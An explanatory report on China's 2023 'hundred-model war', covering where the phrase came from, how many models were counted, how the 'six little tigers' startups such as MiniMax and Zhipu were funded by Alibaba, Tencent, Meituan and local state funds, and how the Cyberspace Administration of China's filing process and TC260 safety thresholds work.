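# China's 2023 "hundred-model war": where the phrase came from and who funded the startups

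## Where the phrase "hundred-model war" came from and whom it described

The "hundred-model war" (百模大战) is the Chinese press's name for the rush by companies, universities and research institutes in China to release their own large language models from early 2023. It followed the launch of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. Within about a year, Chinese developers had released well over a hundred models. Some came from internet companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and others from universities, older AI firms and startups founded after ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024, investors valued six of the startups at more than $1 billion each, and the press called them the "six little tigers".

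A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. It stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers have often advertised their models by how many of these they have. Chinese writers usually say "large model" (大模型), a looser term that also covers models for images and speech. The first and most expensive stage of building one is pre-training, in which the network learns from a huge body of text that nobody has labelled by hand. In Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News*, Gao Yang (2023), in *"百模大战"抢滩智慧未来* (roughly, "The hundred-model war storms the beach of the smart future"), explained that the older small models needed costly labelled data and could then do only one job, while a large model can do many after a little adjustment. A company that owns a good one can therefore sell to customers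 as different as banks, hospitals and game studios.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories had been building large language models for two years before ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examines 26 of them, all from 2020 to 2022. The earliest, dated December 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and came from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit sponsored by the science ministry and the Beijing authorities. A year later, Huawei had a model with 207 billion parameters, the server maker Inspur had one with 245 billion and Baidu had one with 260 billion. All three were larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. State-sponsored laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen funded or built many of the 26.

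Some of these projects were less impressive than their size suggested. Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which Ding and Xiao take as a sign that computing power was short. The Beijing academy's WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, although English-language reports in 2021 called it the largest language model ever trained. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories could use the models. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found only four open to the public, and two of those four required applicants to submit their background and intended use for screening.

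ChatGPT needed no such application, and by Gao's account it had 100 million active users within two months. Chinese companies could now see that the technology made a popular product, but also that they might not be able to buy it, because OpenAI did not offer its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, in China. Ding and Xiao describe Chinese commentators worrying that their country would miss the generative AI revolution. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that the US government had restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training LLMs a month before ChatGPT's release, which gave the worry some basis.

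Baidu presented its chatbot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba began testing its model with businesses on 7 April. The computer-vision company SenseTime followed on 10 April and the speech-recognition company iFlytek on 6 May. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* sorts the entrants into internet companies, computer-vision companies and new startups. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, was among the founders in the last group. The "war" therefore included established companies as well as the venture-backed startups that later became its best-known participants.

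### A phrase from the trade

In 百模大战, 百 means "hundred", 模 is the first character of the word for "model", and 大战 is a great war or battle. Nobody has a firm claim to have coined the phrase. *Hundred Model War*, Alex Colville's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, cites the specialist podcast *OneMoreAI* in March 2023 as "one of the earliest mentions in print". Colville thinks the phrase arose among developers and entrepreneurs at about that time. On the podcast, an entrepreneur whom Colville does not name said that China had to have its own big model and that this stage would end with a few strong ones.

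For some months the wording was not fixed. On 23 June, Lin Zhijia (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, still wrote of a domestic "large model war", at least in the English version. Gao's article of 3 July, published for that week's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, has the four-character phrase in its headline and describes the war as about to break out. On 7 September, Jiang Jie, a vice-president of Tencent, told the audience at a presentation of the company's Hunyuan model in Shenzhen, "A war of a hundred models has begun." Ye (2023) reported the remark for Reuters in *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use*. Later that month another Reuters story, carried by The Japan Times, credited the phrase to "a senior Tencent executive" without naming him. English readers could easily have thought Jiang coined the phrase,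 which was by then at least six months old.

The phrase gained official recognition in December, when the National Language Resources Monitoring and Research Center named it one of the ten new words of 2023. Xinhua's *Buzzwords record changes in lives of Chinese people in 2023* (2023) translates it as "hundred-models campaign", and Beijing Review's *Buzzwords of 2023 reflect transforming China* (2023) as "battle of large models". The center also published a separate list of the year's top ten buzzwords. Colville places the phrase on that list, but the AI entry there was "Large Language Models", according to Xinhua's *Top 10 Chinese buzzwords of 2023 unveiled* (2023).

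Chinese readers would readily see that 百模大战 differs by one character from 百团大战, the Hundred Regiments Offensive, in which the Communist Eighth Route Army attacked Japanese forces in north China from August 1940 to January 1941. That name was nearly literal, since 105 regiments took part, according to Nanjing Agricultural University's *百团大战*. Colville notes the similarity and connects it with state media's enthusiasm for the phrase, which suggested patriotic effort.

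Gao compared the "hundred-model war" to a more recent fight, around 2010, among a great many Chinese group-buying websites, where shoppers band together for a discount. Meituan eventually won. The press called that fight the "thousand-group war" (千团大战), a pun on the name of the 1940 battle, because the character for "regiment" also means "group". The two explanations are therefore compatible, and people in the technology business may well have been thinking more of the group-buying fight. That comparison also fits the podcast entrepreneur's expectation that many companies would enter and a few would survive.

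### What the hundred counted

The Chinese word for "hundred", 百, often just means "a great many", and the published counts differ mostly because they measure different things. Lin cites a *China Large AI Model Map Research Report* that found 79 models with at least one billion parameters by 28 May 2023. Jiang said there were more than 130 LLMs by July but gave no size threshold. The brokerage CLSA also gave a figure of 130 or more in September, in the story that The Japan Times carried, and the match with Jiang's figure makes it doubtful that the two counts are independent. CLSA put China's share of the world total at 40% and the American share at 50%. That implies roughly 325 models worldwide and about 160 in the United States, so on these figures the number alone did not make China unusual.

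Specialised models probably account for much of the higher totals. The Reuters story mentions dozens of "industry-specific" LLMs in addition to the 130. TechNode, a technology news site, reports more than 300 general-purpose and specialised models by the end of 2023. Colville also gives over 300, as of mid-2024, but adds that government statisticians had reported in March that only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. The figure of more than 250 in ITIF's *China's AI Unicorns* (2024) refers to companies working on generative AI, not to models.

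| Date | Count | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2023 | 79 | Models with over one billion parameters | Research report cited by Lin |
| July 2023 | Over 130 | LLMs, no threshold given | Jiang Jie, in Ye |
| September 2023 | At least 130 | LLMs, without dozens of industry-specific ones | CLSA, in The Japan Times |
| End of 2023 | Over 300 | Large models, apparently including specialised ones | TechNode |
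| March 2024 | About 100 | Models able to compete with ChatGPT | Government statisticians, in Colville |
| Mid-2024 | Over 300 | LLMs | Colville |
| December 2024 | Over 250 | Companies | ITIF |

"Hundred" was thus too low for the number of models announced but about right for the number of serious ones, if one accepts the statisticians' judgment of which models were serious. It is unclear how they decided.

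### Waste or selection

Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, made the best-known complaint about these numbers at the Shanghai conference in early July 2024. He granted that foundation models (general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) had let China catch up with the leaders, but said there were now too many of them and too few practical uses. The war, he said, had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". Li had an interest in this argument, since Baidu sold its own model and would gain from having fewer competitors. A year earlier, as Gao reported, he had predicted that every industry would have its own large model. The two statements are consistent if the industry models are adaptations of a few foundation models, which Li would prefer to be Baidu's.

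The complaint still has force, because training is expensive and the American controls limited the supply of chips. Zhang Xin, the co-founder of a computing company, told Lin in 2023 that training a GPT-3-sized model on a thousand chips for a month cost over $12 million, and that prices had risen by more than 25% in half a year. Developers were often paying that much for near-copies of each other's models, while bidding against each other for the same hardware. At a forum in Shanghai that Lin covered, the founder of one model company said the dozen or so recent Chinese releases were very similar and not yet fit to sell.

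State media had argued the opposite before Li spoke. The *Global Times*, a party newspaper, argued in October 2023 that hundreds of models would build up China's AI infrastructure and spread innovation as different industries used them. On 4 July 2024 the *People's Daily* website conceded that the contest had turned into a price war, and welcomed this as a test of companies' ability to innovate and operate. Colville, who reports both articles, is sceptical and quotes an entrepreneur who said companies felt they would look inactive if they did not announce a model.

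Neither side expected most of the models to last, but they disagreed about whether the failed ones would have been worth building. The computing power was useful if the losing companies tried different methods, or brought the technology into hospitals and factories that would otherwise have waited, but mostly wasted if they built the same chatbot many times over. The similarity of the early models supports Li on this point, at least for 2023, though it is weaker evidence about the specialised models that companies built on top of them.

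### From four tigers to six

While Li was complaining about the crowded field, investors and journalists were already picking favourites. Their label followed one from the previous AI boom, when the press called four computer-vision companies, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, the "four little dragons". That is also the Chinese name for the economies known in English as the Four Asian Tigers, which is why KrASIA called the same companies the "Four AI Tigers". By mid-May 2024, South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* was applying the label to Baichuan, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. ITIF's December 2024 list added 01.AI as a fifth but did not yet include StepFun.

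The full set appears in *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, Liu Peilin's *Caixin Weekly* cover story of January 2025. Liu writes that "the market" regarded these companies as the "six little tigers of large models" (大模型六小虎), so the name was already in use, but who used it first is unknown. It never became entirely standard. Chen Weiting (陳韋廷), writing for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes in early 2025, calls them the "six little dragons" and has to distinguish them from a group of Hangzhou technology companies with the same nickname.

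| Company | Founded | Founder | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (智谱) | June 2019 | Tang Jie and colleagues | Tsinghua University research; its own pre-trained model by August 2022 |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | Glow, an app for talking to virtual characters |
| Baichuan (百川智能) | March 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou | Open models, later a focus on medicine |
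| 01.AI (零一万物) | March 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, venture investor and former Google executive | Low-cost training and applications |
| Moonshot AI (月之暗面) | April 2023 | Yang Zhilin, Tsinghua academic | Kimi, a chatbot for very long texts |
| StepFun (阶跃星辰) | April 2023 | Jiang Daxin, former Microsoft vice-president | Models for images, video and speech as well as text |

The founding dates are from Liu. TechNode gives March 2023 for Moonshot and July for 01.AI, and the differences may reflect whether the sources count from registration or public announcement. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) confirms only the year for Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun. Whichever dates are used, only Zhipu and MiniMax of the six companies were in business before ChatGPT.

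The six were grouped by valuation, not by any test of their models. Each was a "unicorn", a private startup that investors valued at over $1 billion. Liu (2025), in *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, reports that Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot, the four "new tigers" of the previous spring, had each passed 20 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion), and that investors liked the founders' records, the quality of the models and the products.

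That largely explains which companies were left out. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had models as prominent as any of the six, but they were established companies that could fund them from other businesses. KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing* puts Tencent's 2025 capital expenditure at 79.2 billion yuan, about four times the valuation that the four most highly valued startups had each passed a year earlier. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose models would soon overshadow all six, was young and small enough to qualify, but it had developed inside a quantitative trading firm with that firm's money and had no valuation from a venture round.

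## Who paid: Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and state funds

DeepSeek's parent could fund it from trading profits. The six tigers had no such parent and raised money from venture capital firms, China's internet companies and, later, funds set up by city and district governments. MiniMax's and Zhipu's funding is the best documented, because both had to disclose their private rounds in detail when they applied to list in Hong Kong. Information on the other four comes mostly from press reports and a few investor disclosures.

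### MiniMax: seven rounds in dollars

Investors in a startup usually buy newly issued shares, so the company keeps the money and every earlier shareholder's percentage shrinks. The pre-money valuation is what both sides agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Dividing the new money by the post-money valuation gives the fraction of the company sold in the round.

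| Round | Last agreement signed | New money ($m) | Post-money valuation ($m) | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2021 | 31.0 | 200.0 | 15.5% |
| Pre-A | March 2022 | 50.0 | 550.0 | 9.1% |
| A | May 2023 | 257.0 | 1,157.0 | 22.2% |
| A+ | July 2023 | 50.0 | 1,600.0 | 3.1% |
| Pre-B | March 2024 | 654.0 | 2,554.0 | 25.6% |
| Pre-B+ | December 2024 | 123.5 | 3,123.5 | 4.0% |
| Pre-B++ | August 2025 | 390.4 | 4,240.4 | 9.2% |

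MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion in total. Only $81 million of that came before ChatGPT's release, though investors already valued the company at $550 million eight months before the release. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* lists the venture firms Yunqi, IDG, GL Ventures and Future Capital among the early backers, along with miHoYo, the company behind the video game *Genshin Impact*. Between May and July 2023, MiniMax's price per share rose 27%, which the company attributes mainly to the launch of Talkie, its entertainment app.

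Alibaba led MiniMax's March 2024 round, in which the company sold a stake of about 26%. Alibaba's 38.2 million shares are almost exactly what $400 million would have bought at that round's price, so it probably invested that amount, about three-fifths of the total. Tencent appears to have invested $50 million in May 2023, by the same calculation. Later rounds diluted both stakes, so published figures for them differ.

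| Investor | June 2024 | June 2025 | Late 2025, before listing | Votes, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 15.66% | 15.04% | 13.66% | 3.64% |
| miHoYo | 7.34% | 7.05% | 6.40% | 1.70% |
| Tencent | 2.96% | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.69% |

Yicai Global wrongly calls these companies and IDG the "controlling shareholders" of MiniMax. Alibaba had bought a large stake, but it had very little power to direct the company because the founders' shares carry ten votes each on most matters. Yan Junjie and his co-founder had about 82% of the votes with 31% of the shares.

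The investors' contracts also gave them a prior claim on the proceeds if the company was sold or wound up, rights to information and to appoint directors, and redemption rights, which let an investor demand that the company buy back the investor's shares. Zhipu's investors had similar terms. They gave up their redemption rights when Zhipu applied to list, but the rights would have revived if the application had failed or if Zhipu had not listed within twelve months. Such terms give a startup a strong reason to list quickly, whatever the state of its business.

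### Zhipu: from venture firms to city governments

Zhipu is a mainland company that raised mostly yuan, while MiniMax's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands and raised dollars. That probably affected who could invest, since local government funds hold yuan and generally back companies registered on the mainland.

| Round | Completed | New money (yuan) | Post-money valuation (yuan) | Largest investors |
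|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel and A | Agreed 2021 | 172m | 852m | Venture funds |
| B1 | February 2023, agreed early 2022 | 208m | 2.11bn | Legend Capital, Qiming |
| B2 | August 2023 | 410m | 3.21bn | Meituan (300m) |
| B3 | January 2024 | 609m | 4.57bn | Capital Today (255m), Ant (150m) |
| B4 | August 2024 | 1.23bn | 7.23bn | Tencent (200m), Shunwei (150m) |
| B5 | November 2024 | 1.36bn | 13.36bn | Ant (400m), Prosperity7 (213m), a Beijing city fund (200m) |
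| B6 | May 2025 | 4.38bn | 24.38bn | A Tianjin fund (950m); Haidian, Pudong and Zhuhai funds (500m each) |

Ant is the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, Shunwei is the investment firm of Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun, and Prosperity7 belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco.

In October 2023 Zhipu announced that it had raised more than 2.5 billion yuan that year from Meituan, Ant, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, a social security fund and others. The closest figure in its later disclosures is 2.25 billion yuan for rounds B2 to B4, which included most of those investors, but the last of those rounds did not close until August 2024. The announced total probably included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

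The announced and disclosed amounts also differ for a later investment in Zhipu. The title of TechNode's *Zhipu secures $1.4 billion strategic investment from Shanghai state funds* (2025) overstates the amount tenfold. The article itself gives one billion yuan ($140 million) from two investors in Shanghai's Pudong district, but Zhipu disclosed only 500 million yuan from a Pudong fund before its listing. TechNode also put the company's fundraising to that point at over 10 billion yuan, while the disclosed rounds add up to 8.36 billion. I would not call any of this deception, as an announced investment may arrive in instalments or not at all, but these differences are a reason to treat the announced totals for the other four startups as upper estimates.

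Government funds invested late in Zhipu's private fundraising. A Beijing municipal fund invested 200 million yuan in round B5, and a Shenzhen fund invested a smaller sum. In B6, funds from Tianjin, Zhuhai, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Pudong and two Beijing districts invested about 3.4 billion yuan, over three-quarters of the round. Together with the earlier Beijing investment, that is roughly 43% of everything Zhipu raised privately. Before Zhipu listed, these funds together held about 16% of the company, each with less than 4%, while the founders and staff shareholding vehicles held 33%.

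Later funding rounds heavily diluted the early backers. Meituan's stake fell from 8.26% in June 2024 to 4.27% a year later, although Meituan sold no shares. Just before the listing, Tencent held 1.73%, the Ant vehicles 4.0% and a company owned by senior Alibaba executives 1.68%.

### The other four, and one that did not last

Alibaba's largest investment was in Moonshot. It invested about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company, according to Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024. The *Financial Times* reported that nearly half of this was credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service. Tencent joined a round in August 2024 at a valuation of about $3.3 billion, and IDG led a $500 million round in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Alibaba's percentage must be lower now unless it bought enough shares in those rounds to maintain it.

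Baichuan began with $50 million from Wang Xiaochuan and people he knew. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi joined a $300 million round in October 2023. By July 2024 Baichuan had raised a total of 5 billion yuan in that series, including new money from state funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and it said it would seek a valuation of 20 billion yuan in its next round. StepFun depended more than the others on its home city, Shanghai. The city's state investment company and its funds were the main investors in a round of several hundred million dollars in December 2024, which Tencent also joined, and Shanghai investors contributed again to a round of over 5 billion yuan in January 2026. 01.AI grew out of Kai-Fu Lee's venture firm, and Alibaba's cloud division led the round that valued it at over $1 billion in November 2023.

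Light Years Beyond might have joined the six startups known as China's AI tigers. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, announced it in February 2023 with $50 million of his own money, and prominent venture investors soon followed. In June he stepped down because of illness, and Meituan agreed to buy the company for about 2.07 billion yuan ($285 million), including assumed debt. Light Years Beyond had about the same amount in net cash, so Meituan was paying almost nothing for the team and its technology. The deal also rescued a colleague's company and let its investors, who had backed Wang more than a product, exit without large losses.

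### What the backers wanted

Investors seldom publish their real reasons, so one has to infer them from what they bought and what else they were doing.

Alibaba sells computing power, and companies that train large models buy an unusually large amount of it. Alibaba backed five of the six tigers, all except StepFun, and Tencent backed five, all except 01.AI. Investing that widely makes more sense as insurance than as an attempt to pick the best model company. Both companies were building their own models, and if those failed, they would at least own part of the competitor that beat them. Meituan was also hedging. It signed its agreement with Zhipu in the first half of 2023, at about the time it was taking over Light Years Beyond.

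Zhipu's list of subsidiaries is the best evidence of why the city funds invested. In October 2024 Zhipu set up a company in Tianjin with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, exactly the amount the Tianjin fund invested. About two-thirds of that fund's money came from companies controlled by one district of the city. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai, all of which supplied money in the same round. Local governments in China compete to attract promising companies for the jobs and tax revenue they bring, and these investments appear to have been tied to Zhipu setting up subsidiaries locally. Registered capital is only a commitment, so it does not prove that Zhipu spent the 950 million yuan in Tianjin.

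Some public funds invested simply to make a profit. The Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) presents a local fund's stake in Zhipu as the start of "a new phase of investment returns". That fund is not among Zhipu's named shareholders, so it presumably invested through another fund. The social security fund and the state insurer China Life, which held about 1.1% of MiniMax, have to pay pensions and insurance claims, so they are probably closer to ordinary investors than to instruments of industrial policy. At Zhipu's IPO price, investors in its final private round had a paper gain of about 74% in little more than a year.

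### Did the cloud money come back?

Critics say investments like Alibaba's are circular. The cloud company invests in a startup, the startup spends the money on the company's cloud services, and the company reports that spending as revenue, which makes growth it funded itself look like demand.

MiniMax's disclosures show roughly how much of Alibaba's investment came back as cloud sales. MiniMax bought $3.1 million of services from Alibaba Cloud in 2023, $10.0 million in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. If Alibaba invested $400 million in March 2024, about 17% of that had come back as sales by September 2025. Those sales were well under 1% of Alibaba's cloud revenue, too little to make the business look much healthier than it was. MiniMax was a customer before Alibaba invested and says it pays standard rates. It might well have bought from Alibaba anyway, since Alibaba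 had about 22% of the Chinese cloud market in 2024.

The charge fits Moonshot better. Credits can only be spent with Alibaba, so if the *Financial Times* was right, perhaps $400 million would return to Alibaba as revenue as Moonshot used them. Moonshot did get computing power, which was scarce, and Alibaba got shares that have since gained in value. But the round's headline size overstated the cash Moonshot could spend on salaries or on a rival's servers. American companies have made similar deals, notably Microsoft with OpenAI.

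MiniMax may soon spend much more on Alibaba Cloud. TechNode reports that in August 2026 the company more than doubled the yearly ceilings on its purchases, from $115 million to $300 million for 2026 and from $135 million to $500 million for 2028. The new three-year total of $1.2 billion is three times Alibaba's apparent investment. MiniMax may spend less than these ceilings allow, and much of the money would now come from its customers and public shareholders. That weakens the circularity argument but supports the theory that Alibaba was buying a future customer. MiniMax also raised the ceiling on what Alibaba may pay for MiniMax's API in 2028, from $1.5 million to $33 million.

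### Whether the state started the wave

State money mostly did not start the wave of startups. The named investors in MiniMax's early rounds were private, and the easily identified state-linked holders, including China Life, owned only about 2% of the company before it listed. State funds invested in Baichuan in 2024, after Alibaba and Tencent had. Local governments invested in Zhipu when it was already worth 12 billion yuan, over five times its valuation in the last round agreed before ChatGPT's release.

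The state paid for much of the earlier work, helping to train the researchers and supporting the laboratories that built many of China's early large models. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, a public university. When it was founded in 2019, a technology-transfer company linked to Tsinghua took 12% and CAS Star, a venture firm with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took about 11%. Private investors took the risk of turning this research into companies, and local governments invested once those companies had established valuations and reputations.

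By 2025 state funds mattered a great deal, at least to Zhipu and StepFun. Dollar venture funds had become more cautious about Chinese AI, and from January 2025 US rules restricted many American investments in it. Without the city funds, Zhipu's last private round would have been under a billion yuan. I think the state kept part of the field going, though that doesn't mean it created the field.

### Small sums by American standards

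OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in one round in October 2024, while MiniMax and Zhipu together raised about $2.7 billion in total as private companies. In August 2025, MiniMax raised $390 million at a valuation of $4.2 billion. A month later, Anthropic raised $13 billion at $183 billion, about 33 times the money at 43 times the valuation. The gap extends beyond the leading companies. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Such counts can miss government money, and they leave out what Alibaba or Tencent spent on their own models, so they exaggerate the difference in total spending on AI, but they are a fair guide to what a startup could hope to raise.

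It is less clear that a lack of money held the Chinese startups back. By late 2025 MiniMax had used only about 30% of what it had raised, and Zhipu 58%, partly because large sums had arrived recently. A shortage of advanced chips could also leave money unspent by limiting how much computing power the companies could buy.

### Backers that became rivals

Alibaba and Tencent competed with the startups from the beginning, and other backers started competing later. Meituan and Xiaomi released their LongCat and MiMo models in 2025, and miHoYo now builds models too. miHoYo's position is particularly awkward because it was a MiniMax customer in 2023 and one of its founders, Liu Wei, joined MiniMax's board that April.

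The startups could hardly have avoided taking money from potential competitors. The Chinese companies with enough cash to invest large sums were mostly companies with a use for AI, and any of them could decide to build its own once the technology became cheaper and better understood. The investors' information rights make the arrangement more uncomfortable, although a minority shareholder does not normally get to see how a model was trained. Investors were also free to back a startup's rivals. Tencent, which has shares in five of the six tigers, has since backed DeepSeek as well.

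## How government approval under the 2023 Interim Measures worked

Startups with enough money to build a model still had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before opening it to the Chinese public. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The other bodies included the economic planning commission and the science ministry, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Part of their job is to help industry grow, which may be why the final rules were milder than the draft the CAC published in April.

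### What changed between April and July

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has English translations of both the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Services to the public in mainland China |
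| Security assessment | Before any public service | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, no deadline |
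| Specific fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

No developer could have met the draft's accuracy standard, because language models generate likely text, which is sometimes false. The political requirements hardly changed. Both the draft and the final measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism and require providers to respect "core socialist values."

The draft also required companies to submit the assessment to the CAC before opening a service. Article 17 of the final text omits this timing requirement, but in practice companies still had to complete the procedure first.

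The law firm Han Kun (2023) stresses that the Interim Measures do not cover research or internal use. A university can train a model, a bank can use one for its own staff, and a company can offer one solely to customers abroad, all without going to the CAC. The measures do cover foreign services that reach users in mainland China, and Article 20 allows the CAC to have them blocked. On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun. The store cited earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates text, images, sound or video.

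### Three procedures with similar names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already had a registry of algorithms when ChatGPT appeared. Han Kun traces it to March 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend videos, news and products, which the deep-synthesis rules extended to generated content in January 2023. The CAC kept this registry and added a separate filing for generative AI models. A lighter registration followed for services that use someone else's filed model. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), assigns this registration to the agency's local offices.

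| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | CAC's algorithm registry |
| Filing (备案) of a generative AI service | A public service built on the provider's own model | Provincial office, then the national CAC |
| Registration (登记) | A public service that calls a filed model, through an API for example | Local CAC office |

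English-language writers often translate all three as "registration", which makes their numbers hard to compare. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* gives a total of 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, roughly ten times the number of filings at that time, because it counts entries in the algorithm registry.

### From the company to the CAC

A company first has to determine whether its service meets the condition in Article 17, which is having "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures do not define this phrase, which comes from 2018 rules on forums, chat groups, live streams and other places where people can express opinions or organise. The authorities read the condition broadly, even though a chatbot that talks to one person at a time fits it awkwardly. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk,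 the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise finds that in practice model filing generally applies to generative AI open to the public, although the exact limits are unclear.

The company usually makes its algorithm filing first. A guide from the Guangzhou city government lists the paperwork: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the information for publication. In a corporate group, the subsidiary that controls a shared algorithm can file it, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*. ChinaTalk explains that some products need only this filing, while for others the authorities then ask for the more demanding model filing.

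For the model filing, the company carries out a security assessment or hires an outside firm to do it. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part sign the report, which goes to the provincial CAC office. According to Bit Wise, officials at this stage repeatedly test the model themselves, whereas the algorithm filing is largely a formality. The provincial office then passes the application to the national CAC, which decides and publishes the names and filing numbers of the services it accepts. Each service must prominently display its model's name and number.

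备案 means putting something on record, which Chinese law formally distinguishes from granting a licence. The difference is small here because officials test the product and can withhold the filing number. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average time to two months by guiding applicants individually, as reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

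### The numbers a chatbot had to reach

The Interim Measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set them on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. A piece of text passes if it contains none of them.

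| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers, separately by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
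| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the test questions itself. TC260 recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, updated monthly, and two banks of at least 500 each for testing refusals. It also recommends a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords.

Suppose a startup has trained a chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find problems in 120, so 97% pass, which is enough. Software then checks 5 million documents, and the startup passes this check if no more than 100,000 have problems. The staff ask the chatbot 1,000 questions and judge 930 answers acceptable, above the required 900. But the chatbot refuses only 280 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, and the minimum is 285. After the startup makes it more cautious, it refuses 291 of those questions, but it also refuses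 24 of the 300 that it should answer, more than the 15 allowed.

The chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so one that avoids every political subject would fail. The developer therefore has to teach it acceptable answers, which takes more work than adding a keyword filter.

A company that misses one of these thresholds can report that it meets the requirements "partially" and explain its plans, and TC260 does not specify what the CAC must do with such a report. Some of the companies being tested also helped write the document, including Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and Huawei were drafters too.

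A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has the 90% pass mark for answers in its main text and the refusal rates and sampling methods in an appendix for reference. The numbers are the same as in TC260-003. The new standard adds rules for models that run on a phone or other device, and its drafters include 01.AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

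### The first approvals

The first approved chatbots opened to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect and six months before TC260-003 was published. There were eight in the first batch, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. The others came from ByteDance, SenseTime, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax.

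Three of the startups later called the six tigers were in the first batch, ahead of Alibaba, which opened its chatbot in September. Moonshot followed in November and 01.AI in January 2024. StepFun did not present its first models until March 2024.

### From 117 filings to 1,245

The CAC published its first full list, of 117 services, in April 2024. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) report later totals. The figures for the end of 2024 come from subtracting the 2025 additions that MLex reports.

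| Date | Filings | Registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 117 | not given | MERICS |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Calculated from MLex |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | not given | Xinhua |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

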